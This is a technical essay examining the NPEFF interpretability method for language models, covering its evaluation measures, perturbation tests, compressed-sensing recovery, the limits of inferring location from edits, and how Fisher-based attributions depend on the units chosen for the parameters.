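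The same thing could happen with NPEFF, since similar inputs tend to have similar gradients. To check, a researcher could draw a random parameter direction h, rank the examples by their sensitivity ‖G(x)h‖², and give the top five to the same raters. If the raters saw themes in most of those groups too, the 78% and 90% would be weak evidence that NPEFF's components are more meaningful than random directions. Parameter gradients may well behave differently from BERT's sentence vectors, but we can't tell from the published ratings. The raters almost never found a theme in random groups of examples, which rules out that people see themes everywhere.

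### Shared labels and shared predictions

Naming a component requires judgement, so Matena and Raffel also use two measures that a program can compute. A component is "prediction-tuned" if the model gives the same prediction for all of its top 16 examples. It is "tuned to labels but not predictions" if the top 16 all have the same correct label but the model's predictions for them differ.

Matena and Raffel treat the second measure as the clearest evidence of polygenic behaviour, where several factors influence one prediction. The decomposition doesn't use the correct labels, so a component whose top examples all have the same label probably represents something relevant to the task. If the model's predictions on those examples still vary, something else must have outweighed that factor on some of them. If the behaviour were monogenic, they would expect every component to be prediction-tuned.

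The table gives the percentages for six methods on SmolLM2-360M. "Label only" means tuned to labels but not predictions. TriviaQA has no label-only figure because it has no fixed set of labels.

| Task and measure | NPEFF | G-NPEFF | Gradient clustering | Sparse autoencoder | SVD of gradients | SVD of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2: prediction | 69.1 | 69.5 | 100.0 | 10.2 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
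| SST2: label only | 15.0 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 0.98 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Yahoo: prediction | 35.7 | 94.7 | 99.9 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Yahoo: label only | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CLINC150: prediction | 22.9 | 87.1 | 96.9 | 3.5 | 9.4 | 0.4 |
| CLINC150: label only | 20.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| TriviaQA: prediction | 27.4 | 85.7 | 75.5 | 2.1 | 5.6 | 0.2 |

NPEFF has the highest label-only share on all three tasks with fixed labels. It also comes first on Yahoo Answers and SST2 with a larger SmolLM2 model. On GPT2 Medium, it comes first on Yahoo Answers and ties with G-NPEFF on SST2. Matena and Raffel attribute the low scores of sparse autoencoders to the activations, which contain much information irrelevant to the prediction. That is a disadvantage for explaining outputs, but a sparse autoencoder could still describe well how the network represents its inputs, and neither measure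 would reflect that.

I think the measure favours the method it was devised for to some extent, and the problem starts with the claim about monogenic behaviour. A single mechanism can produce many different predictions. For example, the top questions for one TriviaQA component are about the number of sides of a dodecahedron, faces of a tetrahedron and edges of a cube. The answers differ, but one mechanism for recalling facts about shapes could produce them all. So a low share of prediction-tuned components is weak evidence that several factors are at work.

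Gradient clustering is also handicapped on SST2 by its sensitivity to the gradient's sign, which has little to do with putting each example in one group. With two outputs, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" point in opposite directions. Two reviews that are sensitive to the same parameter direction therefore have opposite gradients if the model predicts them differently, and a cluster with a single centre can't represent both. NPEFF avoids this problem because it uses ggᵀ, which is the same for g and −g. This difference alone could explain much of why 100% of the clusters are prediction-tuned, compared with 69.1% for NPEFF. A clustering method that ignored the sign would be a fairer comparison.

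The label-only measure also depends on the model making mistakes. If 16 examples share a correct label but the model's predictions differ, at least one prediction is wrong, so every method would score zero on a task that the model solved perfectly. SmolLM2 gets only 63.8% of SST2 right without labelled examples in its prompt. Suppose it had a constant bias towards "negative". The top examples for a component that represented positive wording would then all have positive labels but mixed predictions. That component would count as evidence of polygenic behaviour, even though the second factor was only the bias.

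On CLINC150, similar wording could produce the same pattern. The dataset has about 157 requests per intent, many of them close paraphrases. Groups of similarly worded requests would often share a label, and would count as label-only whenever the model answered them inconsistently. A baseline that grouped the requests by their text alone would show how much of the 20.5% similar wording explains. The share also falls to 13.7% when the program learns the directions from one half of the requests and takes the top examples from the other half.

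The comparison between NPEFF and G-NPEFF on CLINC150 is the most reliable. Both run the same algorithm on the same requests and model, but only NPEFF uses information about outputs other than the predicted one. The label-only share is 20.5% for NPEFF and 1.8% for G-NPEFF, so those other outputs must carry information about the correct intent that the gradient for the predicted output mostly lacks. The two methods score alike on SST2 because it has only two outputs, so they decompose the same matrices. On Yahoo Answers the effect is much smaller in absolute terms, since 1.9% of 2,048 components is about 39.

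### A network with a known program

With an ordinary network, it is hard to tell whether a component's name is correct, because nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 preprint, Matena and Raffel therefore tested NPEFF on a small transformer that implements a program they had written. They used TRACR, which converts a program directly into a transformer's weights without training.

The task is a simplified form of language inference. Each input has a premise and a hypothesis, both made up of a quantifier ("all" or "some"), a subject, a fixed verb and an object. For example, "All cows eat grass" entails "some bovines eat plants". The real inputs use a hierarchy of 23 items, taken from the types of building in an image dataset. The program checks whether each subject is a subtype of the other, whether the premise's object is a subtype of the hypothesis's object, and which quantifiers appear.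 It combines the results into "entails" or "neutral" and is always right.

Because the program is known, a computer can label every input with the values of these intermediate steps. A component counts as matching a concept if all of its top 128 examples have the same property. With 32 components, 30 (94%) matched at least one programmed concept, compared with 92 (72%) when there were 128 components. Some of that drop may come from the criterion, since a narrower component may not have 128 strong examples.

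This is better evidence than a rater's impression, because the concepts were fixed before anyone looked at the components. But it tests only the inputs, and a component could collect inputs with a certain property without its direction pointing at the weights that compute that property. Some matches are also almost guaranteed. A sentence of this kind can entail another only if its object is a subtype of the other's object, so any component whose top examples all had the answer "entails" would match that concept.

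A compiled network is also an unusually tidy test case, because its program was written as separate steps and its weights implement them separately. A trained network may spread one step over many weights and use the same weights for several steps. The test has only two possible answers, so every per-example Fisher matrix in it has rank one, and the result doesn't show how well NPEFF separates factors in tasks with more outputs.

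Other known-answer tests may turn out differently. Mayner compared ways to group the parts of a different decomposition and found that Fisher similarity did worse than checking which parts were active together (*Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an informal write-up).

### Predicting what examples in the prompt will do

Matena and Raffel also use the components to study in-context learning, the improvement that a language model often shows when its prompt includes a few solved examples. The model might learn the task from the examples, or it might already be able to do the task and learn only what form the answer should take.

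On SST2, SmolLM2-360M is right 63.8% of the time with a "zero-shot" prompt, which contains no solved examples, and 91.6% of the time with a prompt that contains six. Matena and Raffel chose the six by drawing 50 random sets and keeping the one that did best on 1,024 reviews.

They then built a classifier from the zero-shot components alone. A component counts as positive if at least 12 of its top 16 reviews have "positive" as their correct label, and as negative if at least 12 have "negative". Components that meet neither threshold are left out. For a given review, the classifier adds up the coefficients of the positive components and those of the negative components, then picks the label with the larger total.

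This classifier was right 88.7% of the time. Its answers matched those from the six-example prompt 89.0% of the time, but matched the zero-shot model's only 69.2% of the time. Matena and Raffel conclude that much of the gain from the examples comes from adapting to how the task is presented, using behaviours the zero-shot model already has.

Given their accuracies, the classifier and the six-example prompt would agree on about 82% of the reviews if their mistakes were independent. They agree on 89%, which implies that the classifier fails on about half of the reviews that the prompt gets wrong, compared with 11% of all reviews. One would expect shared mistakes if both relied on the same behaviours, but also if some reviews were ambiguous or mislabelled.

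A version built from gradient clusters was less accurate, at 84.8%, and agreed with the six-example prompt on 86.3% of reviews. By the same arithmetic, it shares about 59% of the prompt's mistakes, slightly more than NPEFF's version does, so its lower agreement comes entirely from its lower accuracy. Matena and Raffel take these results as a sign that NPEFF handles polygenic behaviour better, but the agreement figures are no extra evidence that NPEFF's components are closer to what the model does with six examples.

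The bigger limitation is that the classifier's votes come from the correct labels. With 512 components and 16 reviews each, setting the votes takes up to 8,192 labels, compared with six in the prompt and 1,024 for choosing that prompt. The votes are crude, since each component counts fully or not at all, so the classifier has less freedom to fit the labels than one with thousands of finely adjusted weights. But it still uses labels that the zero-shot model never gets. Its accuracy shows that the zero-shot model's sensitivities contain enough information to separate positive from negative reviews, but not that the six examples work by reweighting the same components. A more direct test of that would be to compute the matrices again with the six examples in the prompt and see whether the same components appear with different coefficients.

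## Testing a component by changing the parameters

A component's direction implies something that reading examples can't check. If the parameters move along it, the model's predictions should change a lot on the component's top examples and little on most others. Matena and Raffel test this by changing the parameters and running the model again. In the 2026 version, the test has five steps:

1. Take the component's direction hⱼ, which is still in its projected form.
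2. Remove its overlap with the directions of other components, except those very similar to it.
3. Recover a full parameter vector from the projected one.
4. Scale this vector to a fixed length and make two altered models, one by adding it to the parameters and one by subtracting it.
5. For each altered model, divide the mean KL divergence on the component's top examples by the mean on random examples. The higher of the two results is the component's KL ratio.

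A ratio of 1 means the change disturbs the top examples no more than any others. The 2023 preprint used 128 top examples and 10,000 random ones. It had no third step because each entry of its shortened vectors still belonged to a single parameter.

### Removing the overlap

The second step, orthogonal rejection, makes h₁ perpendicular to h₂ by subtracting the part of h₁ that lies along h₂. Suppose h₁ and h₂ both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is c. Before the subtraction, a step along h₁ has c² times as much effect on the second component as on the first. After the subtraction, a step of the same length along the new h₁ has no effect on the second component, but only 1 − c² times the original effect on the first.

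Rejecting a direction with cosine similarity c = 0.3 removes 9% of the effect, and this rises to 64% at c = 0.8. The 2023 version therefore rejects only directions whose absolute cosine similarity is below 0.35. Small losses can still add up, since rejecting a hundred mutually perpendicular directions with a similarity of 0.05 each would remove a quarter of the effect. Directions above the threshold are not rejected, so the perturbation also disturbs predictions that depend on them. Matena and Raffel found that the unmodified direction already worked well and that rejection made it more selective.

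### Recovering 300 million numbers from 16,192

The projected direction has 16,192 entries, and the model has about 300 million parameters once the embeddings and normalisation parameters are left out. Infinitely many parameter vectors have the same projection. Compressed sensing chooses among them by assuming that the right one is sparse, meaning that nearly all its entries are zero. If P is the projection matrix and h the projected direction, the method looks for the vector x that minimises

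‖x‖₁ subject to Px = h

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Take two parameters and the single equation x₁ + 2x₂ = 2. The shortest solution is (0.4, 0.8), whose absolute values sum to 1.2. The solution with the smallest sum is (0, 1), which has only one nonzero entry. But if the original vector was (2, 0), this answer is wrong, and nothing in the equation reveals the mistake.

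In practice, the program minimises ‖x‖₁ plus a penalty for any mismatch between Px and h. It repeatedly corrects x to reduce the mismatch and then shrinks every entry towards zero. This takes a few seconds and needs only multiplications by P and its transpose. Matena and Raffel set the solver to a single inner iteration because that gave the best results in their perturbation experiments. The reported KL ratios therefore benefit from some tuning on the same experiments.

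The method can recover only a few hundred nonzero entries, judging by a common rule for projections with normally distributed random entries. Under this rule, recovering k nonzero entries out of n takes about 2k·ln(n/k) measurements. With 300 million parameters and 16,192 measurements, k is about 600. On TriviaQA, where the projected vectors have 8,192 entries, it is about 300. NPEFF uses a different kind of projection matrix, so these estimates give only the order of magnitude.

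Real directions are almost certainly less sparse than that. The 2023 version kept the 65,536 largest entries of a BERT factor, about a hundred times as many, and the truncated matrices were still poor approximations. SmolLM2 is a different model, but there is little reason to expect 600 parameters to capture its components.

A wrong vector can still have the right effect. If an example has gradient g, its projected row is Pg. The full-length vector Pᵀh satisfies

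g · Pᵀh = Pg · h

so, to first order, a step along Pᵀh changes every prediction exactly as the projected decomposition implies. In the two-parameter example, Pᵀh is (2, 4). For an example whose gradient is (2, 0), the true vector (2, 0) and the vector (2, 4) both have an inner product of 4 with the gradient, while the sparse answer (0, 1) has an inner product of zero.

Pᵀh involves nearly every parameter, so it doesn't identify the ones that matter. For the dimensions used here, it would typically be about 136 times as long as the true direction, and a step of length 20 along it would move the model only about 0.15 along the component. The solver's result falls somewhere between this dense vector and a truly sparse one. It may therefore be an effective way to change the model's predictions on the component's top examples without identifying the parameters involved. A high KL ratio doesn't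 show whether it identifies them.

### A different perturbation for diagonal components

A component of the diagonal variant, which the 2023 preprint also tested, has a non-negative size hᵢ for each parameter but no sign. Matena and Raffel built its perturbation from a method for merging models. They imagine a corrupted copy of the network in which every parameter θᵢ has moved by the same amount δ, up or down, and average it with the original. The weights in the average depend on how important each parameter is to the component and to the dataset as a whole. After rearrangement, the change in parameter i is

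sᵢδ · λhᵢ / ( (1 − λ)fᵢ + λhᵢ )

where sᵢ is 1 or −1, fᵢ is the parameter's diagonal value in the dataset Fisher matrix, and λ sets the balance between the two models. With λ = 0.5, a parameter three times as important to the component as to the dataset moves by 0.75δ. In the reverse case it moves by 0.25δ. Parameters with almost no importance to either stay put.

Choosing the sign of each parameter's change is harder. Matena and Raffel compute the slope of the KL divergence on the top examples and move each parameter in the direction that raises the divergence. But at the original parameters this slope is zero for every parameter, because the KL divergence has its minimum there, so the rule applied literally would take its signs from rounding errors. It can work only if the program computes the slope at slightly shifted parameters, which the published formula doesn't mention.

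A randomised search then adjusts δ and λ until the mean KL divergence on the top 128 images falls between 0.25 and 0.35. This is a large change, comparable to moving a prediction from 50/50 to about 84/16. The search runs six times per component, and the result is the geometric mean of the ratios. In the preprint, the low-rank components instead get a step of fixed length 0.1, which is partly why its diagonal and low-rank ratios aren't directly comparable.

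### Checking the size of the matrices

The coefficients that determine a component's top examples don't depend on αᵢ, the norm of an example's matrix before rescaling, but the predicted KL divergence is proportional to it. If the top examples happened to have unusually large αᵢ, almost any change to the parameters would affect the model's predictions on them more than on random examples, and the KL ratio would be high even if the change had nothing to do with the component.

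Matena and Raffel therefore also compute a norm ratio, the mean matrix norm of the top examples divided by the mean norm of random ones. For NPEFF on SmolLM2-360M, it was 0.82 on SST2, 0.95 on CLINC150 and 0.93 on TriviaQA. The top examples' matrices have slightly smaller norms than average, so size doesn't explain their stronger response. Dividing the KL ratio on SST2 by the norm ratio raises it from 16.5 to about 20.

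On a task with two outputs, each example's Fisher matrix has rank one, so its trace equals its norm. The mean KL divergence from a small step in a random direction is proportional to the trace. The norm ratio on SST2 is therefore also the KL ratio that random directions would produce, on average, for the same top examples.

### Results on two language models

The table gives geometric means over the tested components, which keeps a few very selective components from dominating the average. For example, the geometric mean of ratios 2 and 32 is 8, while their ordinary mean is 17.

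| Model and task | NPEFF | Gradient clustering |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M, SST2 | 16.5 | 3.79 |
| SmolLM2-360M, Yahoo Answers | 22.0 | 14.2 |
| SmolLM2-360M, CLINC150 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| SmolLM2-360M, TriviaQA | 45.1 | 33.0 |
| GPT2 Medium, SST2 | 37.0 | 3.77 |
| GPT2 Medium, Yahoo Answers | 34.4 | 9.66 |

NPEFF's directions are more selective in every row, but the size of the lead varies greatly. On SST2, the lead is far larger than the variation between runs. Five random seeds on SmolLM2 gave ratios from 13.2 to 16.5. The table shows the highest of these, but even the lowest is more than three times the ratio for clustering.

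On CLINC150, the five seeds gave 9.4, 12.5, 13.6, 16.9 and 21.6. The clustering result of 10.4 lies inside that range, so the results on this task are only weak evidence that NPEFF is better. Matena and Raffel describe the variation across seeds as minor, which is fair for SST2, but the CLINC150 results differ by more than a factor of two. They suggest that the CLINC150 results vary more because they tested only 32 components there, compared with 128 on SST2.

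Clustering may score lower because a cluster's centre includes whatever its examples share with all the others. Suppose every gradient is an equal mixture of one common direction and one direction specific to its group, and all these directions are perpendicular to each other. A step along a group's centre then has a quarter as much effect on other groups as on its own, so the KL ratio is about 4. If a decomposition gave the common direction its own component, a step along the specific direction alone could leave the other groups almost unchanged.

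### Why the cheaper variant often scores higher

On SmolLM2, G-NPEFF is often even more selective than NPEFF, although it uses only the gradient for the predicted output. This is probably due in large part to the kind of component it finds. On CLINC150, far more of G-NPEFF's components than NPEFF's have top examples that all share one prediction. A perturbation that lowers the score of that prediction affects all the top examples in the same way.

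The parameter change also hardly affects a random request for which the model assigns that answer a low probability. The factor p(1 − p) from the logistic model applies here too, and it is 13 times as large at a probability of 0.5 as at 0.02. NPEFF also finds components whose examples share a correct label but not a prediction. On some of those examples, the model may already assign the shared label a low probability, so the change can't lower it much. These components can therefore do worse on this test even if they represent something real.

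Uniform predictions can't be the whole explanation, since gradient clusters have even more uniform predictions than NPEFF but are less selective. G-NPEFF's advantage also didn't hold on GPT2 Medium, where it scored 30.6 on Yahoo Answers, below NPEFF's 34.4. Both scored 37.0 on SST2, as expected, because the two methods decompose the same matrices there. Directions from the SVD of the gradients scored 14.7 on SST2 and 5.40 on Yahoo Answers.

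### How demanding the test is

The test is partly circular. An example gets a high coefficient because, according to its Fisher matrix, the prediction is sensitive to the component's direction, and the test then finds the same sensitivity. Using new examples doesn't remove the circularity, because their coefficients also come from their own Fisher matrices.

This selection alone can produce a high ratio. Suppose we rank the 60,000 SST2 examples by their sensitivity to a random direction, then perturb the model along it. If the inner products between the gradients and the direction follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the top 128 examples will respond about 11 times as strongly as the average example. Such a direction would barely move any prediction, but the ratio doesn't show this, because divergences of 0.0011 and 0.0001 give the same ratio as 1.1 and 0.1. A useful control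 would be to test a random direction on its own top examples and report the absolute divergences as well. The norm ratio doesn't provide this control, because it keeps the component's top examples fixed.

Choosing between two signs adds a further upward bias. Under the small-change formula, adding and subtracting a vector have the same effect, so the signs differ only when the step is too large for the formula. For example, in the logistic model with a "yes" probability of 0.9, the formula predicts a KL divergence of 0.18 when the score changes by 2 in either direction. The exact value is 0.11 if the score rises and 0.29 if it falls. If a component's ratios for the two signs are 10 and 20, the test records 20, although their geometric mean is about 14. Choosing the sign on half the examples and measuring the ratio on the other half would avoid this bias.

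The 2026 experiments use large steps. Their perturbation has a length of 20, compared with 0.1 for the low-rank perturbations in the preprint. A perturbation of length 20 changes each parameter by only about 0.001 if it is spread evenly over 300 million parameters, but by about 0.8 if it is spread evenly over 600, which is very large for a weight in a language model.

Large steps can lower the ratio as well as raise it. In the logistic model at 50/50, suppose a perturbation changes one example's score four times as much as another's. The ratio of their KL divergences is 16 for tiny steps. It falls to 11 when the larger change in score is 4, and to about 5 when it is 20, because the KL divergence stops growing quadratically. In a deep network the ratio could also rise, since a large change in early layers alters how later layers respond. A direction with a high ratio at length 20 is therefore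 selective at that length, which matters to someone who wants to alter the model, but the Fisher approximation may still be inaccurate there.

### Trying to repair faulty heuristics

If a direction affects one group of predictions more than others, it might be useful for correcting mistakes. Matena and Raffel tried this in the 2023 preprint with their language-inference model. They added 64 new components, trained on examples that the model got wrong, to the 512 they had already found. For 41% of the new components, the model was wrong on at least half of the top 16 examples, compared with 4.3% of the original components.

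Some of these reflected a sensible rule applied to inconsistently labelled data, while others reflected flawed or completely wrong rules. Matena and Raffel perturbed the model along 48 components that they took to represent incorrect heuristics, this time with a step of length 0.3. Four of the 48 perturbations raised accuracy by at least 0.5%. They describe this result as mostly a proof of concept.

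Four successes out of 48 is a low yield, but a component's direction gives little reason to expect more. Certain predictions are sensitive to changing the parameters along that direction, but the change won't necessarily improve them. With three possible answers, changing a wrong prediction may produce the other wrong answer. Matena and Raffel suggest adding information from the gradient of the loss, which, unlike the direction, depends on the correct answer.

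Even the four gains don't show that the perturbations repaired a heuristic. The model was trained on one inference dataset, MNLI, and tested on another, SNLI. A perturbation that made the model slightly more likely to answer "neutral" could raise accuracy on SNLI without affecting any particular heuristic. To distinguish these explanations, one could check whether the newly correct answers are concentrated among the component's top examples, and how often random perturbations of the same length raise accuracy as much.

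### Does a successful edit reveal a location?

Matena and Raffel wrote in 2023 that the perturbations help verify that the heuristics they found reflect processing the model actually uses. Many interpretability researchers use similar reasoning. They find a part of the network that seems responsible for a behaviour, edit it, and treat it as confirmation if the behaviour changes as expected.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) questioned this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that the language model GPT-J completes correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, which corrupts the subject of a sentence with noise, restores the original internal values at a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. They then applied ROME, which rewrites a fact by editing a single layer, at various depths of the network.

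Facts were no easier to rewrite at the layers where tracing had located them. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Part of the reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But because edits work at nearly every layer, a successful edit can't confirm that a fact is located at a particular one.

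Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing and strengthening facts. Tracing and editing results were most closely linked when the edit forced the correct answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses, but even then tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation. They suggest that tracing measures where information about a fact is present as the model runs, while editing measures where an intervention can override it.

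In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) extended the argument by looking for the best possible edit at each location. They used Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. An earlier method had selected the 16 heads from which a simple classifier could best tell truthful from untruthful answers. Applying that method's own edits to the selected heads improved the model's answers much more than applying them to 16 random heads, and the difference was highly significant.

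The difference disappeared when Wang and Veitch instead trained the edits to raise the probability of truthful answers and lower that of untruthful ones. Training the edit at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training it at all the heads, but so, often, did training it at 16 random heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each as effective on their own, though none of the five had stood out in the classifier's results.

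Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit alone gives little or no evidence of where a behaviour is located. Their experiment covers one model and one broad behaviour, and other behaviours may depend on fewer places. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that inferring location from a successful edit isn't valid in general. The experiment also shows that random locations are a fair control only if the edits made there are as good as those at the favoured location. The same caution applies to hand edits based on parameter decomposition.

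NPEFF's test takes the direction of the perturbation from a decomposition, whereas these experiments train the perturbation to produce a particular answer. The test measures whether the effect is selective, so the KL ratios support the claim that certain predictions respond more strongly than others to certain directions. The further claim that each component corresponds to a specific subset of parameters with a specific function is subject to the problem that Wang and Veitch describe.

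Suppose a component's direction is spread over millions of parameters, and a researcher keeps only a random half of its entries. Its inner product with each example's gradient falls by roughly half, for both the top examples and the others. Doubling the step restores the effect and leaves the KL ratio about the same. The discarded half would work equally well, so two sets with no parameters in common could pass the same test. To argue that a component's parameters are special, a researcher would have to train the most selective perturbation possible on random sets of parameters of the same size, and show that it does worse on new examples.

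## Where sensitivity and use come apart

Reading a Fisher matrix as an account of how a model works means assuming that the model uses the parameters its prediction is sensitive to. In the 2026 version of their paper, Matena and Raffel link sensitivity and use with an "if and only if". The two-weight logistic model shows that a prediction can be sensitive to a weight the model does not use for it, and that the model can use a weight the prediction is not sensitive to. Here, a model uses a weight for a prediction if setting that weight to zero would change the prediction.

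### Sensitive but unused

When both weights are zero, every entry of the matrix for the input (1, 1) is 0.25, the highest value possible for this input. But removing either weight, or both, doesn't change the prediction, because they are already zero.

This happens because a slope measures how the prediction would change if a weight changed. The weight's current value affects the slope only indirectly, through the probability p. A weight of 0.001 and a weight of 1 with the same slope have the same diagonal entry, but the formula predicts that removing the larger one would cause a million times more divergence.

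Fine-tuning with LoRA starts from a case like this. LoRA adds the product of two small matrices to a layer, and one of them usually starts at zero, so at first the addition doesn't affect any prediction. The gradient for the zero matrix is still nonzero, or training could never begin. The gradient for the other matrix is exactly zero, because the model multiplies that matrix's output by zero. A Fisher matrix computed at this point would show sensitivity only to the zero matrix, even though the predictions use neither.

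The KL formula handles all of this correctly. Removing the weights means choosing δ = −θ, so when θ is zero, the predicted divergence is zero. It is a mistake to infer importance from the matrix without specifying the change to the parameters. A pseudo-Fisher vector is computed from slopes alone, so it also doesn't show how much of the model's current parameters lies along it.

### Used but insensitive

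If both weights are now 3, the score for (1, 1) is 6 and the probability of "yes" is 0.9975, due entirely to the two weights. But every entry of the matrix is about 0.0025, roughly 100 times smaller than when the weights had no effect.

| Weights removed | Predicted KL divergence | Exact KL divergence | Probability of "yes" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.011 | 0.039 | 0.953 |
| Both | 0.044 | 0.68 | 0.5 |

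The formula's estimate is too low by a factor of 3.5 for one weight and 15 for both. At a score of 6 the logistic curve is nearly flat (saturated), and the formula uses that slope all the way to zero, although the curve gets much steeper as the score falls.

NPEFF's rescaling then removes even the difference in size. The matrix for (1, 1) has a norm of 0.5 when the weights are zero and about 0.005 when they are 3. Dividing each matrix by its norm gives the same result, a matrix with every entry equal to 0.5. The decomposition therefore gets identical data from the two models, even though the weights contribute nothing to the first model's prediction and fully determine the second's. Matena and Raffel had a good reason to rescale, since a few outlying examples dominated their early runs. A user can also keep the original norms and report them next to the coefficients. But the norm measures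 sensitivity too, so in this example it would wrongly suggest that the model with zero weights uses them more.

With more than two outputs, rescaling the matrix for a confident prediction also magnifies the effect of answers to which the model gives almost no probability. Suppose the probabilities are 0.997, 0.002 and 0.001. Almost all of the matrix then comes from the contrasts between the winning answer and its two rivals, weighted in proportion to the rivals' probabilities. If the slopes are of similar size, about two thirds of the rescaled matrix comes from the contrast with the rival at 0.2%. A high coefficient for such an example may therefore have more to do with why the model gives a wrong answer some small probability than with how it reached the right one.

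One remedy is to use the slopes of the scores instead of the slopes of the log-probabilities. In the logistic model, the slope of the score is the input x, whatever the weights are, so it doesn't saturate. When x = 1, removing a weight of 3 lowers the score by 3. But this method loses the connection to the KL divergence, and it doesn't prevent saturation inside the hidden layers of a deeper network.

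Another remedy keeps the KL divergence and recomputes the matrix along the way. For the logistic model,

KL = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) δᵀ F(x, θ + tδ) δ dt

where F(x, θ + tδ) is the matrix for the same input after a fraction t of the change. If the matrix stayed constant, the integral would reduce to ½δᵀFδ. Evaluating it at four evenly spaced points for the removal of both weights gives 0.70, close to the exact 0.68. In a deep network the equation holds only approximately, and each point needs a new matrix for every example. Someone who already knows which weights to remove can get the exact answer by running the model without them, which takes one forward pass.

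### The same model in different units

Suppose a programmer stores the first weight as w₁ = 10v and trains v instead. The model computes the same function, but a small step in v moves the score ten times as far as the same step in w₁, so the slope for the first parameter is ten times as large. The table compares the two versions with both weights at zero.

| Quantity | Parameters w₁ and w₂ | Parameters v and w₂ |
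|---|---|---|
| Predicted KL divergence on (1, 1) from adding 0.2 to both weights | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Rank of the matrix for (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Norm of the matrix for (1, 1) | 0.5 | 25.25 |
| First parameter's share of the diagonal | 50% | 99% |
| Similarity of the rescaled matrices for (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0.96 |

The last row matters most for NPEFF because NPEFF's components depend on these similarities. In the original units, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, and a single component can account for at most half of the two matrices. In the new units, a single component along v accounts for 98% of both. A researcher would now conclude that the two predictions share their processing, even though the model's behaviour has not changed.

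The perturbation test also depends on the choice of units. In the original units, a step along the direction for (1, 1) doesn't change the prediction for (1, −1). In the new units, the direction for (1, 1) is proportional to (10, 1), and a small step along it disturbs the prediction for (1, 1) only 4% more than the prediction for (1, −1). Making it perpendicular to the other direction would restore the selectivity, but the cosine similarity of the two is 0.98, and Matena and Raffel's 2023 method stops making directions perpendicular at 0.35.

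Real networks with ReLU units can be rescaled without changing their function. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, so multiplying its input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. If one layer's weights are multiplied by α and the next layer's are divided by α, the network's function stays the same. The gradient for the first layer's weights is divided by α, and the gradient for the next layer's is multiplied by α. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this rescaling to study a different question, whether networks generalise better when their loss is flat around the trained parameters. It shows that one can make the curvature of the loss as large as one likes by choosing α.

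The effect on similarity is just as strong. Suppose two predictions have gradients that are perpendicular in the first layer and identical in the second, and all of these gradients have the same length. If the predictions' rescaled Fisher matrices have rank one, their similarity is 0.25. Doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's raises this to 0.89, and the reverse lowers it to 0.003. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) points out that each hidden neuron can have its own factor, so a network with thousands of hidden neurons has thousands of these arbitrary choices. Transformers have such choices even without ReLU. In an attention layer, one weight matrix produces the values that the layer passes on, and a second multiplies them with nothing nonlinear in between, so scaling one matrix up and the other down by the same factor leaves the output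 unchanged.

The KL divergence between two models doesn't depend on how they are parameterized, as Dinh and colleagues note. The same is true of the rank of the Fisher matrix F, and of the predicted divergence ½δᵀFδ as long as δ describes the same change to the model. Norms, diagonals and cosine similarities depend on the parameters' units.

A trained network's units are arguably not arbitrary, since training produced them. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) makes a related point about Dinh and colleagues' argument, that the ordinary curvature, not an invariant substitute, governs how gradient descent moves. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also favours one particular value of α. These are good reasons to use ordinary gradients to study training. They are weaker reasons to use them to explain what the trained model computes,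 because two networks with the same function would still get different explanations. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) treats invariance as necessary for measures of generalisation, since training may end at any of the equivalent settings, but not as sufficient to make a measure useful. Both claims seem right for attribution too.

The standard way to get invariance is to weight the inner product of two gradients by the inverse of the dataset Fisher matrix, as Jaakkola and Haussler's Fisher kernel does. In the example, this gives a similarity of zero in both sets of units. But it would also give zero for any other two inputs whose gradients point in different directions, because the dataset has only two gradients and the model has two parameters. Large networks have the same problem. The 23,700 requests in CLINC150 have at most 150 independent gradients each, or about 3.6 million in all, against some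 300 million parameters. If those gradients are linearly independent, the exact weighting makes them all perpendicular to one another, leaving no similarity between them to decompose. Keeping only the strongest directions or adding a stabilising constant avoids this, but either one makes the result depend on the units again. Rosser's gradient atoms use both.

A practical check is to rescale the network's parameters at random, in ways that leave its function unchanged, and repeat the decomposition. Components that disappear depended on how the parameters were scaled. Some structure may well survive. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) reports that rescaling a two-layer ReLU network changed its curvature and could change how its training examples lined up with the directions of strongest curvature, but that those directions remained connected to the boundary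 between the model's classes.

### Redundant paths

At (3, 3), each weight partly compensates for the loss of the other, so removing both causes almost nine times as much divergence as the two separate removals added together. A network with a true backup is more misleading. Suppose the model's score is the larger of w₁x₁ and w₂x₂, with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 2.9, and the input is again (1, 1).

| Weight removed | Predicted KL divergence | Exact KL divergence |
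|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.20 | 0.0002 |
| w₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The first weight, w₁, determines the score, and its entry is the only nonzero one in the Fisher matrix. If w₁ is removed, the second weight compensates and the prediction hardly changes, so the removal test, unlike the Fisher matrix, wrongly suggests that the model doesn't use w₁. Neither test detects the second weight, and only removing both weights together shows that the second can produce nearly the same prediction without the first.

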